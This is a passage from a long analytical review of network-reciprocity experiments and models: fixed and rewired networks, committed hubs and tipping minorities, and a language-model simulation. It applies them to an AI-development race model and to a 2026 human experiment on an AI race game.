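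A high benefit alone might have produced this result, so Rand and colleagues checked in two ways. When they controlled for the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c), the difference in the last round remained but was only just significant (P = 0.047). They also ran shuffled versions of the three favourable combinations, in which players had as few neighbours and as much to gain but did not keep the same neighbours. Cooperation kept falling and ended lower than on the fixed rings (P = 0.033), so keeping the same neighbours made a difference.

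The evidence that k is the exact threshold is weaker. In each of the three favourable combinations, b/c was at least 1.5 times k, so a rule such as b/c > 1.4k would sort the nine combinations the same way. The evidence that cooperation stabilised online comes from only seven rounds, in which a slow decline would be hard to see. The laboratory experiment is better evidence of stability, but it covered only one combination.

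This evidence supports the fixed-network claim but not the heterogeneity claim, because a ring has no hubs and Rand and colleagues never varied how evenly the links were spread. They even suggest that regularity in a network can contribute to cooperation. The theory they tested also gives little support to the argument about AI, because its extensions to uneven networks mostly predict that hubs make cooperation harder.

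### Clusters and spontaneous defection

Rand and colleagues explain the result by assortment, which measures how much cooperators cluster together. It is the average share of cooperators among cooperators' neighbours minus the average share among defectors' neighbours. If 60% of cooperators' neighbours cooperate and 40% of defectors' neighbours do, assortment is 0.2.

In the donation game, cooperators earn more than defectors if assortment is above c/b. For each link, a cooperator gives up c but receives more than a defector does, by b times the assortment. When b/c is 6, an assortment of 0.17 is enough, but when b/c is 2, it has to exceed 0.5.

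Clusters of cooperators formed quickly when b/c was greater than k. In the other combinations, assortment did not differ significantly from zero, and defectors earned clearly more than cooperators. Where clusters formed, defectors no longer earned significantly more (P = 0.152). Clustering therefore roughly made up for the cost of cooperating, but this result does not show that cooperation became the more profitable choice.

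The clusters survived partly because few cooperators inside them switched to defection. When b/c was greater than k, cooperators whose neighbours had all cooperated switched 5.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% when b/c was no greater than k. Defectors whose neighbours had all defected switched to cooperation about equally often in both cases (17.4% and 15.7%).

In the theory, random switching also raises the b/c ratio required for cooperation. Rand and colleagues calculated that at a random switching rate of 5.1%, b/c must exceed 3.35 with two neighbours and 4.99 with four. All three of their favourable combinations meet this stricter condition.

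But the theory treats the switching rate as a given, while in the experiment it depended on the game. Players apparently judged from the payoffs whether cooperation could succeed, and defected less if they thought it could. Rand and colleagues suspect that switching rates were high in the German lattice experiment for the same reason, because players correctly saw that the game was unfavourable to cooperation. If so, cooperation among people can fit the rule even when they don't behave like the agents it was derived for.

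Rand and colleagues mention one way this could happen. When b/c is greater than k, the benefit from a single cooperating neighbour covers the whole cost of cooperating. With b = 60 and four neighbours, a cooperator pays 40 points and gets 60 back from the first neighbour who cooperates. With b = 20, the same player needs two cooperating neighbours to break even. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it would roughly follow the rule, even if they never compared themselves with anyone.

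### Earlier experiments against the rule

Most earlier experiments on fixed networks had not met the condition, and Rand and colleagues offer this as the reason cooperation failed in them. For games without a single cost and benefit, they use the general ratio introduced earlier, Q = (R + T − S − P) / (T + P − R − S), and the condition becomes Q > k. Q is about 5.67 for the payoffs in Aragón and Madrid.

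Their comparison includes two experiments that mainly studied what happens when players can change their links, but also had groups on fixed networks. These are Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, and Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*. It also includes a 2007 experiment by Kirchkamp and Nagel, who left players to work out the payoff table from the results of each round.

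| Experiment | b/c or Q | Links per player | Condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassar | 4 | 4 | No (equal) |
| German students, 4 × 4 lattice | 3 | 4 | No |
| Madrid students, 13 × 13 lattice | 5.67 | 8 | No |
| Suri and Watts | 2.67 | 5 | No |
| Rand, Arbesman and Christakis | 2 | 3.25 on average | No |
| Wang, Suri and Watts | 2.2 | 5 | No |
| Kirchkamp and Nagel, many neighbours | 5 | 10 | No |
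| Kirchkamp and Nagel, few neighbours | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Aragón, lattice | 5.67 | 4 | Yes |
| Aragón, heterogeneous network | 5.67 | 3.13 on average | Yes |

None of these fixed networks sustained high cooperation. This is compatible with the rule in the first seven rows but not in the last three, so the earlier experiments alone gave no reason to believe the rule. The evidence for it comes from the ring experiments.

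Rand and colleagues also point out that in four of the earlier experiments (Cassar's, the one by Suri and Watts, and the two with changing links), players couldn't see what their neighbours had earned. They couldn't have copied successful neighbours, so the theory would not predict stable cooperation there even with a higher ratio. This matters less if people rarely copy high earners even when they can see the earnings.

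Kirchkamp and Nagel's result is fairly easy to discount. People who don't know the payoffs have to experiment to learn them, and experimenting breaks up clusters. The Aragón result is harder to explain, because the students had the payoff table and had answered questions about it before they started.

### The exception in Aragón

The average number of links may be the wrong measure for a heterogeneous network. Konno's approximation instead uses the average number of links that a member's neighbours have. We can roughly estimate this from the formula that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues used to assign links. If links form regardless of how many each student has, the neighbours' average is the mean of k² divided by the mean of k, which is 14.7/3.17, or about 4.6, still below 5.67. The lattice needs no such correction, and cooperation fell there too.

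When Q > k, the rule predicts only that cooperators will outnumber defectors in this game in the long run, not that they will take over completely. Cooperation among the students ended at about 30%, well short of the majority the rule predicts.

Rand and colleagues give two reasons for not counting Aragón against the rule. The first is that the Aragón researchers ran each network only once. This is a weakness when comparing the two networks, but less of one when judging whether cooperation was stable on either. The lattice alone had 625 people, about as many as 26 of the online ring sessions, and chance differences between players should largely average out in a group of that size.

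Their second reason is that the students were only 17 or 18 and may have experimented more than adults. The rates of spontaneous defection fit this. The lines fitted to the lattice data suggest that students who had cooperated along with all their neighbours defected in the next round about 42% of the time, compared with 5.1% on the favourable rings. With four neighbours, a rate of 5.1% already raises the required ratio to 4.99, so 42% would raise it well above 5.67.

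So the theory can explain the collapse once it includes the switching rate. But it doesn't explain why the students switched so often in a game that met the condition, when players on the rings switched less in such games. Rand and colleagues have no direct evidence that age was the cause.

Researchers on the other side attribute the Aragón result to moody conditional cooperation. *Reputation drives cooperative behaviour and network formation in human groups* argues that this habit makes cooperation decay on any fixed network. This fits the Aragón result well but does not easily explain the ring results, where spontaneous defection was almost three times as common in the unfavourable games as in the favourable ones. People who followed the same habit in every game would not show this difference.

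The two accounts are compatible if the habit depends on the game. People may largely ignore who earned what in the last round but still decide, after reading the rules, how readily to cooperate and how quickly to give up. The temptation to defect could then matter separately from Q. In Aragón, a defector surrounded by cooperators earned 43% more than a cooperator in the same position. On the favourable rings, a defector earned 33% or 20% more. Temptation can't fully explain the results either, because the figure was also 20% on the ring with b/c = 6 and k = 6, which did not meet the condition.

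The Aragón experiment also counts against the break-even explanation. A student who cooperated with a defector earned 0, the same as if both had defected, so cooperating could never leave anyone worse off than in a group where everybody defected. People who cooperate as long as they don't lose by it should have kept cooperating, but most students didn't.

### Later tests of fixed networks

*Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments* (Li, Jusup and colleagues, 2018) reports another test on rings, with students at two Chinese universities. The main experiment had 225 participants, who played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. Some kept the same two neighbours throughout, and others got two random opponents every round.

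The median player cooperated in 38% of rounds with fixed neighbours on a ring and in 4% with random opponents. Cooperation with fixed neighbours rose slightly after the first ten rounds. When Li and colleagues gave players four fixed neighbours instead of two, the median fell to 9%.

This confirms that lasting neighbours can help and that the benefit shrinks as people have more of them. It fits the exact rule less well. Two cooperators earned 2 each, two defectors earned 0, and a defector who met a cooperator earned 4 and left the cooperator with −2. Q is therefore 2, the same as the number of neighbours, so under the strict rule cooperation should have kept falling, as it did in the online experiment when b/c equalled k.

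Li and colleagues ran only two sessions of each version, and their test treated the players in a session as independent. A gap of 34 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Players on the fixed ring also varied widely, with the middle half spanning 45 percentage points.

In another version, players with two fixed neighbours could also choose to punish, giving up 1 point per neighbour to take 4 from each. Median cooperation was almost unchanged at 37%, but median earnings per round fell from 1.52 to 0.58, about what people earned with random opponents. Li and colleagues suggest that players often took punishment as an attack rather than a request to cooperate.

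Direct reciprocity might explain why fixed neighbours help, if copying successful neighbours doesn't. It is the tendency to cooperate with those who have cooperated with you, so it requires meeting the same people again. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) presents a model based on this idea. Its cooperators stop playing for a while with any neighbour who exploits them, then try again. From time to time, each agent estimates what it would earn over the next few rounds as a cooperator and as a defector, and picks the better option without ever seeing what its neighbours earn.

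In this model, cooperation can spread from a cluster of only two cooperators and take over if b/c is high enough, and the required ratio rises with the number of links each agent has. If agents look very far ahead and each reconsiders its choice about once in 25 rounds, an agent with one cooperating neighbour out of two prefers to cooperate when b/c is above about 1.5. For an agent with one cooperating neighbour out of four, the ratio must be above about 1.9. Agents with shorter horizons need higher ratios, and those who look only one round ahead always defect.

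So a rule similar to b/c > k can arise without imitation. Hubs play a different role than in the imitation models. Dercole and colleagues found that uneven links help cooperation only if the hubs cooperate from the start, and harm it if most hubs defect.

The model doesn't describe the ring experiments exactly, because its agents can refuse to play with one neighbour while cooperating with another. Players on the rings had to treat all their neighbours alike, so they couldn't reciprocate with each one separately. A player who defected to punish one neighbour also hurt the others. This does less damage with two neighbours than with six, which may partly explain why cooperation was easier when k was low.

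An experiment without this restriction supports the idea. *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks* reports that participants who could choose separately for each partner cooperated as much on fixed networks as on networks they could change. Much of the poor record of fixed networks may therefore come from an experimental rule that doesn't apply to many real relationships.

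### Networks that people can rewire

When people have to treat all their neighbours alike, letting them choose their neighbours promotes cooperation more reliably than fixing the network. Rand, Arbesman and Christakis found that cooperation stayed high when players could change their links often, but declined when they could change them only rarely, when the network was fixed, and when it was shuffled. Players tended to cut links with defectors and form new ones with cooperators, so defectors lost partners. The benefit-to-cost ratio was only 2, which is too low to favour cooperation under the rule for fixed networks.

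*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) examined how behaviour spread between players. In relatively fixed networks, people tended to adopt both cooperation and defection from their neighbours. In networks that changed more, defection still spread this way but cooperation didn't. People there were fairly likely to start cooperating whatever their neighbours did, perhaps because they wanted to keep or attract partners.

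Wang, Suri and Watts gave players more control over their links. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, starting with five links each. At regular intervals, players could cut any of their links without the other player's consent, or propose a link to anyone, who could refuse it. When players could do this every round or every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined on fixed networks. Cooperation collapsed in the last few rounds whether or not players could change their links. Even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly.

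The network's shape can't explain the cooperation. Players kept adding links, and when they could make three or more changes per round, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by round 4. Cooperation was very high in this nearly well-mixed population, although the theory of fixed networks predicts defection in well-mixed populations.

Players also didn't often punish defectors by leaving them, and only 10% of the changes were deletions. Wang, Suri and Watts attribute this to the payoffs, since a cooperator gained 4 points from a new link with another cooperator but saved only 1 by dropping a defector. When they raised the loss from meeting a defector to 5 points and made two linked defectors lose 1 point each, deletions rose to 22% of changes. In seven of the nine games with rewiring, cooperation was above 90% for nine of the 12 rounds. So for rewiring to work well, being linked to a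 defector has to be worse than having no link.

These figures may overstate what a new group of people would do. Only 108 different people took part in the 94 games, averaging about 21 games each. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions and adjusted for experience, but the players as a group knew the game, and often each other's style of play, far better than the students in Aragón did.

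Shirado, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks*, ran 90 networks with 1,529 participants, each of whom played only once. They varied how many pairs of players could change their link in each round. Cooperation was highest at intermediate rates. When links changed too slowly, people kept many links, including those with defectors. When links changed too quickly, defectors reattached to cooperators faster than cooperators could get away, and cooperators began to defect in response.

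Wang, Suri and Watts found no such drop in cooperation when players could change links often, probably because new links in their experiment needed both players' agreement. In Shirado and colleagues' experiment, the program picked a pair at random and let one of the two decide alone whether to form or cut the link, so a defector could link to a cooperator who didn't want the link.

Letting people move away from defectors may not be enough to increase cooperation. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez, 2015) tested this with people who could move around a partly empty grid, and found no noticeable effect on cooperation. Clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as the cooperators at the edge grew tired of being exploited.

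The shape of a network can affect cooperation when defection automatically ends a relationship. In an experiment reported in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* (Gallo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a randomly chosen player either did a favour for a neighbour or permanently lost the link to them. A favour cost more than one relationship was worth but less than two. Suppose three people are all linked to each other and one refuses a favour. That link breaks, leaving two of them with one link each. One link isn't worth a favour, so the remaining links will break too. The person who refused therefore loses two relationships, which together are worth more than the favour would have cost.

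Participants deleted fewer links on networks where refusal would set off such a chain than on networks where it wouldn't. This difference appeared only after they had practised against computer players, and it was largest where the consequences were easiest to work out. The mechanism relies on people thinking ahead, unlike the one in the hub simulations, which relies on copying whoever earns most.

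### What the rule implies for the short AI race

The rule for fixed networks also gives a prediction for the AI race model, although neither Rand and colleagues nor the researchers behind the race model worked it out. If u stands for (1 − p_r)s, the short race has R = 1/2, S = 0, T = u and P = u/2, so the general ratio becomes

Q = (1 + u) / (3u − 1).

Setting Q greater than k and solving for u gives the condition for safety to be favoured on a homogeneous network:

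(1 − p_r)s < (k + 1) / (3k − 1).

As k grows, the right-hand side approaches 1/3, which is the limit for a well-mixed population. With s = 1.5, the condition gives these values:

| Rivals per developer | Safety is favoured if p_r is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.74 |
| Everyone (well-mixed) | 0.78 |

If each developer has four rivals, a fixed network would thus remove the top 18% of the safety dilemma's range at any speed s. The remaining range still includes the whole part where the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, which ends at 0.67. The network would help there only if each developer had two rivals.

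The calculation assumes a large network in which every developer has the same number of rivals and is either always safe or always unsafe. It also assumes death–birth copying, weak selection and a separate prize for each pair of rivals. "Favoured" means that a lone safe developer among unsafe ones is more likely to take over than a lone unsafe developer among safe ones. If developers switched at random at the 5.1% rate seen on the favourable rings, the limit for four rivals would move from 0.70 to 0.71.

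The ring experiments offer only indirect support for applying this to people. Their players faced Prisoner's Dilemmas, while at a p_r of 0.70 the race is a coordination game. The copying rule matters even more, because under the pairwise copying used in the AI race simulations, the same theory predicts no gain on a large homogeneous network and leaves the limit at 0.78. This agrees with the simulations' lattice results.

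## Can a few well-connected actors who always play safe bring the others along?

Cimpeanu and colleagues proposed concentrating regulation on a few well-connected developers because, in their simulations, these few could lead many others to play safe. They tested the idea with committed actors, who always play safe whatever they earn (modelling papers often call them "zealots"). A law that bound only the largest developers might have a similar effect.

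### Committed hubs in the AI race

The simulations used the same scale-free networks of 1,000 developers. The researchers ranked developers by number of links and made them always play safe, one at a time from the best-connected down, until the top 10% were committed. They counted a developer as a hub if it had at least a third as many links as the best-connected one. A Barabási–Albert network of this size should have only about ten such hubs, or 1% of the population.

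The researchers tried two levels of p_r, the probability of a disaster, in each race:

| Race | p_r | Better for developers overall | Effect of committed hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | Safety | Safety rose sharply |
| Short | 0.1 | Unsafe development | Unsafe development fell gradually |
| Long | 0.3 | Safety | One committed hub usually made everyone safe |
| Long | 0.1 | Unsafe development | Beneficial risk-taking quickly disappeared |

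In the short race at p_r = 0.5, most of the improvement came from making the hubs always play safe. Adding the next-best-connected developers helped less, and the effect soon levelled off. When the researchers started with those developers and added the hubs last, safety rose less sharply.

Cimpeanu and colleagues don't give a minimum number of committed hubs for the short race, but a very small number isn't enough. In one test they committed a random tenth of the hubs to playing safe, which may mean a single developer per network. When they also raised these hubs' payoffs so far that neighbours would always copy them, safety improved only slightly. This is probably because a neighbour that switches to playing safe loses to its unsafe rivals and then copies one of them. In a well-mixed population, committing 10% of all developers to playing safe had very little effect on the rest.

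### Why neighbours follow a committed hub

As in the earlier hub simulations, neighbours copy a committed hub because it earns more than they do. In the short race with s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.5, a committed hub with 40 rivals, half of them safe, earns 20 × 0.5 = 10, in units of the whole prize per round. An unsafe neighbour with two rivals earns at most 1.5, so if it compares itself with the hub, it almost certainly copies it. Commitment prevents the hub from switching to unsafe development early on and spreading that instead, as an ordinary hub could.

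As with ordinary hubs, this influence would largely vanish if developers compared earnings per race instead of totals.

The hub's influence also depends on how many developers are safe at the start. Developers in the simulations start with random strategies, so about half are safe. If all 40 of the hub's rivals were unsafe, it would lose every race and earn about 0.7 from product sales, while an unsafe neighbour with two rivals would earn about 1.1. A committed hub might therefore achieve little when all other developers are unsafe, which is when a regulator would need it most.

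### One hub in the long race

The most striking claim concerns the long race. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that a single committed developer, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe if it held the largest hub. But the payoffs show that this hub had an easy task. With their settings, a developer earns the following per round:

| p_r | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
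|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 0.68 | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 2.04 | 1.16 |

In both rows, playing safe earns more than playing unsafe, whatever the rival does. At p_r = 0.3, two safe developers also earn more than two unsafe ones, so there is no dilemma. Unsafe hubs can still spread their strategy because their many links give them high total payoffs. Committing the largest hub to playing safe removes much of that influence.

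At p_r = 0.1, developers would do better if all were unsafe, but each still gains by playing safe. The committed hub leaves them about 13% worse off than if all were unsafe. The hub doesn't persuade anyone to give up an individual advantage in either case, so the 0.1% result is weak evidence about the short race, where developers must give up an advantage to play safe.

### Planting cooperators among people

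Suri and Watts tested committed actors in their public goods game by having a computer play four of the 24 positions. In 30 games, the computer players contributed either everything or nothing in every round. The researchers placed them so that almost every person had exactly one of them as a neighbour, and did not tell people that some neighbours might not be human.

Planted contributors raised the 20 people's contributions, and planted defectors lowered them. For each extra point the planted contributors gave, the people together gave between 0.8 and 1.38 points more, depending on the network. The differences between networks are uncertain because each figure comes from only two to four games. Each planted player had five human neighbours, so the effect was roughly 0.2 points per neighbour. A planted player who gave five points more than a typical person would raise each neighbour's contribution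 by about one point out of ten.

People didn't see their neighbours' earnings, and a full contributor earns less than someone who free-rides on the same neighbours. The planted players therefore had some influence without looking successful. This gives some support to the idea that committed actors can bring others along, but the response was far weaker than in the AI race model, where copying is nearly certain.

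In 20 further games, Suri and Watts put the four planted contributors in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two planted neighbours and others had none but were two links away from one. People with two planted neighbours contributed more than people with none but less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free-riding more tempting. People two links away contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in all-human games, so the positive effect reached only direct neighbours.

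Suri and Watts conclude that planted cooperators should be spread out so that they directly reach as many people as possible. A hub would also reach many people directly, but every player in this experiment had five links, so the experiment can't show whether a hub influences each neighbour as much as an ordinary player does.

The choices of the students in Aragón suggest a smaller effect. Suppose one of a student's two neighbours is a hub that cooperates all the time instead of 39% of the time. According to the lines fitted to the students' choices, this would raise the student's own cooperation rate by only about one percentage point. Students who had just cooperated would be slightly more likely to cooperate again, but students who had just defected would not respond.

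### Does cooperation spread further?

Fowler and Christakis (2009), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, had reported effects over longer distances. They reanalysed public goods experiments in which 240 people played six rounds in groups of four and never met the same person twice. When one member contributed an extra unit, each of the others contributed about 0.19 units more in the next round, with new partners. Those partners then contributed about 0.07 units more in the following round. The effect reached a third step (0.06 units) only in a version where players could punish each other.

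Fowler and Christakis estimate that each extra unit a player contributed in the first round led others to contribute three more over the whole game. Withholding a unit had the opposite effect. Even so, contributions in the game without punishment declined over time.

Suri and Watts object that these steps are not distances in a fixed network. Each person moved to a new group every round, so a chain of influence partly reflects people carrying their own habits from one group to the next. In a fixed network, a person two links from a cooperator has other neighbours who stay the same, and their influence may outweigh the cooperator's. Both studies found a direct influence of about 0.2 units per unit contributed, but they disagree on whether any influence remains at the second step. The experiment with planted players tests this more directly for a fixed network.

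*Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* adds that selfish behaviour may spread more easily than cooperation. On fixed networks, having only cooperating neighbours instead of none roughly doubled the odds that a defector would start to cooperate and cut the odds that a cooperator would switch to defection by about 90%. These estimates imply that replacing one defector among a player's four neighbours with a committed cooperator would raise the odds that a defecting player starts to cooperate by about 20% and cut the odds that a cooperating player defects by over 40%. Committed cooperators may therefore be better at keeping others cooperative than at converting defectors.

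These figures are weaker evidence of cause and effect than those of Suri and Watts. Nobody planted the cooperative neighbours, so they may have cooperated partly because the player had done so earlier. The analysis also covers only direct neighbours, so it can't show whether behaviour spread further.

Players in this experiment could not see what their neighbours earned. In three earlier experiments where they could, defection spread but cooperation did not. The researchers suggest that seeing defectors earn more may have discouraged people from copying cooperators. If so, making earnings visible would help a committed hub only when the hub clearly earned more than its unsafe neighbours.

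### When a minority tips the whole group

Committed minorities have been much more successful in coordination tasks, where people gain by making the same choice as others. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the program paired group members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The two earned money if they gave it the same name and lost money if they didn't.

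Once everyone in a group was using the same name, the researchers added confederates who insisted on a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% were, and in one case a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

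Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose the name that would have worked best with their recent partners. By chance, some people meet several confederates in a short time and switch. Each switch makes others more likely to meet users of the new name and switch too, and if there are enough confederates, the new name keeps spreading. For people who remember about 12 partners, the model's tipping point is 24.3% in a large group. The researchers stress that 25% is not a universal figure.

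This kind of tipping works only if the new choice becomes better for an actor once enough others have made it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma part of the safety dilemma, playing safe is never better for an actor, however many rivals play safe. In the coordination part it can be, but often only if well over half of the rivals play safe.

The table applies the same model to the short race to show how much this matters. It assumes a large well-mixed population that starts out unsafe, with s = 1.5. Each developer remembers 12 rivals and chooses whatever would have earned more against them.

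| p_r | Safe play pays if this share of rivals is safe | Committed share needed to tip the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Never | No share is enough |
| 0.70 | More than 82% | About 60% |
| 0.75 | More than 60% | About 38% |
| 0.78 | More than 50% | About 24% |

A minority of about a quarter would therefore be enough only at the highest values of p_r in the safety dilemma. At a p_r of 0.70, it would take a committed majority to tip the rest. Fewer might be enough if they were hubs, because more developers would meet them. The naming experiment can't show this, because anyone in a group could meet anyone else, so the confederates had no special positions.

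### Language models at the hubs

Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, varied the personalities of the best-connected agents, using language models instead of people. In the main simulation, 50 agents on a scale-free network played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent ran on a small language model prompted with one of 16 personality types. Qiu gave the five best-connected agents either a warm, cooperative personality ("pro-social") or a commanding, goal-oriented one ("rational") and assigned the others random types.

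Cooperation was 28.0% with rational hubs and 67.5% with pro-social ones. The increase from 28% to 67% is therefore a comparison between two opposite interventions. With random personalities at the hubs, cooperation was already 43.8%. Further runs gave the same ranking but gains of very different sizes:

| Run | Rational hubs | Random personalities | Pro-social hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, main run | 28.0% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
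| 50 agents, second run | 36.8% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| 50 agents, third run | 27.5% | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| 100 agents | 31.0% | 46.0% | 66.9% |
| 300 agents | 38.8% | 46.2% | 61.5% |

Pro-social hubs raised cooperation by 6 to 24 percentage points compared with random personalities. Part of this gain is the hubs' own cooperation, because the published rates cover the whole network. Five hubs in a network like this are probably in 40% to 50% of all links, so replacing them changes the average even if nobody else reacts. Suri and Watts avoided this problem by counting only the human players.

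The agents also had information that would make a hub's personality unusually influential. Each prompt gave the opponent's personality type as a four-letter code (ESFJ for the pro-social hubs), so an agent could respond to the code before the hub had done anything. The prompt also gave the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the last round, but not their earnings. Any influence the hubs had therefore did not come from agents copying high earners, as it does in the AI race model.

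Qiu warns against extrapolating the results to human society and describes the models' personalities as "statistical mimicry". The simulation is a reason to run the experiment with people, but it doesn't show how they would respond. The closest human evidence is the ultimatum-game experiment described earlier. In that experiment, however, fair-minded people at the hubs could punish an unfair neighbour, which a developer can't do to its rivals just by playing safe.

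## What do people and language models do when the game is an AI race?

The experiments described so far used abstract games. In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, one of the researchers behind the race model, reported an experiment in which people played an AI race game, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Players responded to their rival's last move but showed little sign of responding to the size of the risk.

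### The rules

Participants played online in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Each round also paid a small amount:

| | If the rival plays safe | If the rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe company earns | 1 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe company earns | 2.4 | 2 |

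From round 5 onwards, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company with the most steps then won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and companies that tied split it.

Unsafe choices created a risk of a setback that wiped out everything a company had earned in the race. This risk was the share of rounds in which the company had played unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Only the winner faced it, or both companies if they tied. A company that lost the race kept its earnings from the rounds, however often it had played unsafe.

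Here is an invented race of six rounds with a maximum risk of 60%:

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's steps | B's steps | A's risk so far | B's risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 1 | 1.5 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2.5 | 3 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 4 | 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5.5 | 5 | 45% | 30% |
| 5 | Safe | Safe | 6.5 | 6 | 36% | 24% |
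| 6 | Safe | Safe | 7.5 | 7 | 30% | 20% |

A wins by half a step. It has 9.4 units from the rounds and 100 from the prize, but a 30% chance of losing it all, so it ends up with about 77 on average. B is certain to keep its 7.6 units, because its 20% risk doesn't apply when it loses the race.

If B had played unsafe in round 6, the two would have tied, each with 59 units and a 30% risk, which is worth about 41 units on average. One more unsafe move would therefore have gained B over 30 units on average, although B couldn't know that the race was about to end.

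The table also shows that safe moves reduce the risk from earlier unsafe ones, which makes a little unsafe play very attractive. Over nine rounds, a company that plays unsafe once against an always-safe rival wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, its risk is only 10%, and it can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 if both always play safe.

### Risk made little difference

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 participants from 172 pairs and the 2,888 choices they made from round 2 onwards.

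The researchers preregistered two predictions, publishing them before they collected the data. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's appetite for risk, measured by which of six gambles each person picked, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. People played unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%.

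A simple version of the theory predicts a large difference between these two groups. If companies can only be always safe or always unsafe, their average earnings over a race of nine rounds are as follows:

| Maximum risk | Two safe companies, each | Two unsafe companies, each | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
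| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

By the tests used earlier for the race model, the safety dilemma in this game covers maximum risks from about 13% to about 66%. The 60% group falls within that range and the 90% group above it, so imitation should lead to unsafe play at 60% and safe play at 90%. But the two groups behaved alike, perhaps partly because people could mix their moves and a single unsafe move had little downside at any risk level.

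Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, after seeing that people didn't behave as their model had predicted. Unsafe play was more common in this group, at 64.0%, and simple tests found a statistically significant difference from each of the other groups. But those tests treat the two members of a pair as independent, although they were reacting to each other. The groups also played at different times, and 69% of the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% of the others. The effect of the maximum risk was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for pairs and for these differences between groups. It therefore remains unclear whether even a ninefold increase in risk changed what people did.

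### What predicted an unsafe move

After these null results, the researchers looked for patterns in how each race unfolded. The table gives the results of their fullest model, in which a positive coefficient means unsafe play was more likely.

| Situation | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe move |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's last move was unsafe | 0.607 (P = 0.002) | 83% higher |
| The player is one step further ahead | −0.296 (P = 0.048) | 26% lower |
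| The player's first move was unsafe | 0.217 (P about 0.06) | 24% higher |
| The player's own last move was unsafe | −0.193 (not significant) | 18% lower |

The rival's last move mattered most. A player who would otherwise play unsafe half the time would do so about 65% of the time after an unsafe move by the rival.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the study's title suggests. The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players have just played safe, and it means that each step behind raises the odds of an unsafe move by 34%. Adding up the model's coefficients for the other cases gives a rise of 8% if only the rival has just played unsafe. If the player has just played unsafe, each step behind lowers the odds by 16% when the rival has just played safe and by 19% when the rival has also played unsafe. When the researchers estimated a single effect of position for all cases,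 players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, but not significantly. The effect after mutual safe play is also no longer significant (P = 0.113) if the model leaves out the player's first move.

Even the response to the rival is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers preregistered a type of model that allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others throughout the race. In that model, the coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (P = 0.057), and the strongest predictor is the player's own last move. People who had just played unsafe were less likely to do so again. Part of the apparent response to rivals may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

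Fernández Domingos and Han note that these patterns come from exploratory analysis and don't establish cause and effect, because every move depends on the whole history of the race. They also kept the competition the same in all groups. No one developed a technology without a rival or raced for a smaller prize, so the experiment can't show how much unsafe play was due to competition. Their advice to reduce competitive pressure is plausible but goes beyond what they tested.

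### From two players to a network

People in the race seem to respond to what others do, as they did in the network experiments, but not in quite the same way. In Aragón, students who had just defected hardly responded to their neighbours' cooperation. In the race, players responded to an unsafe rival whether or not they had just played unsafe themselves, and if anything more strongly when they had. Responding is easier in a two-player race because a player can answer the one rival directly, while a player with four neighbours must make one choice for all of them.

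The network model of the race leaves out such responses because its developers are either always safe or always unsafe. To interpret their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model that adds two strategies. Both copy the rival's previous move, but one starts safe and the other starts unsafe. When agents strongly favour successful strategies, this model predicts almost entirely unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60% and almost none above it, which is very different from how people played.

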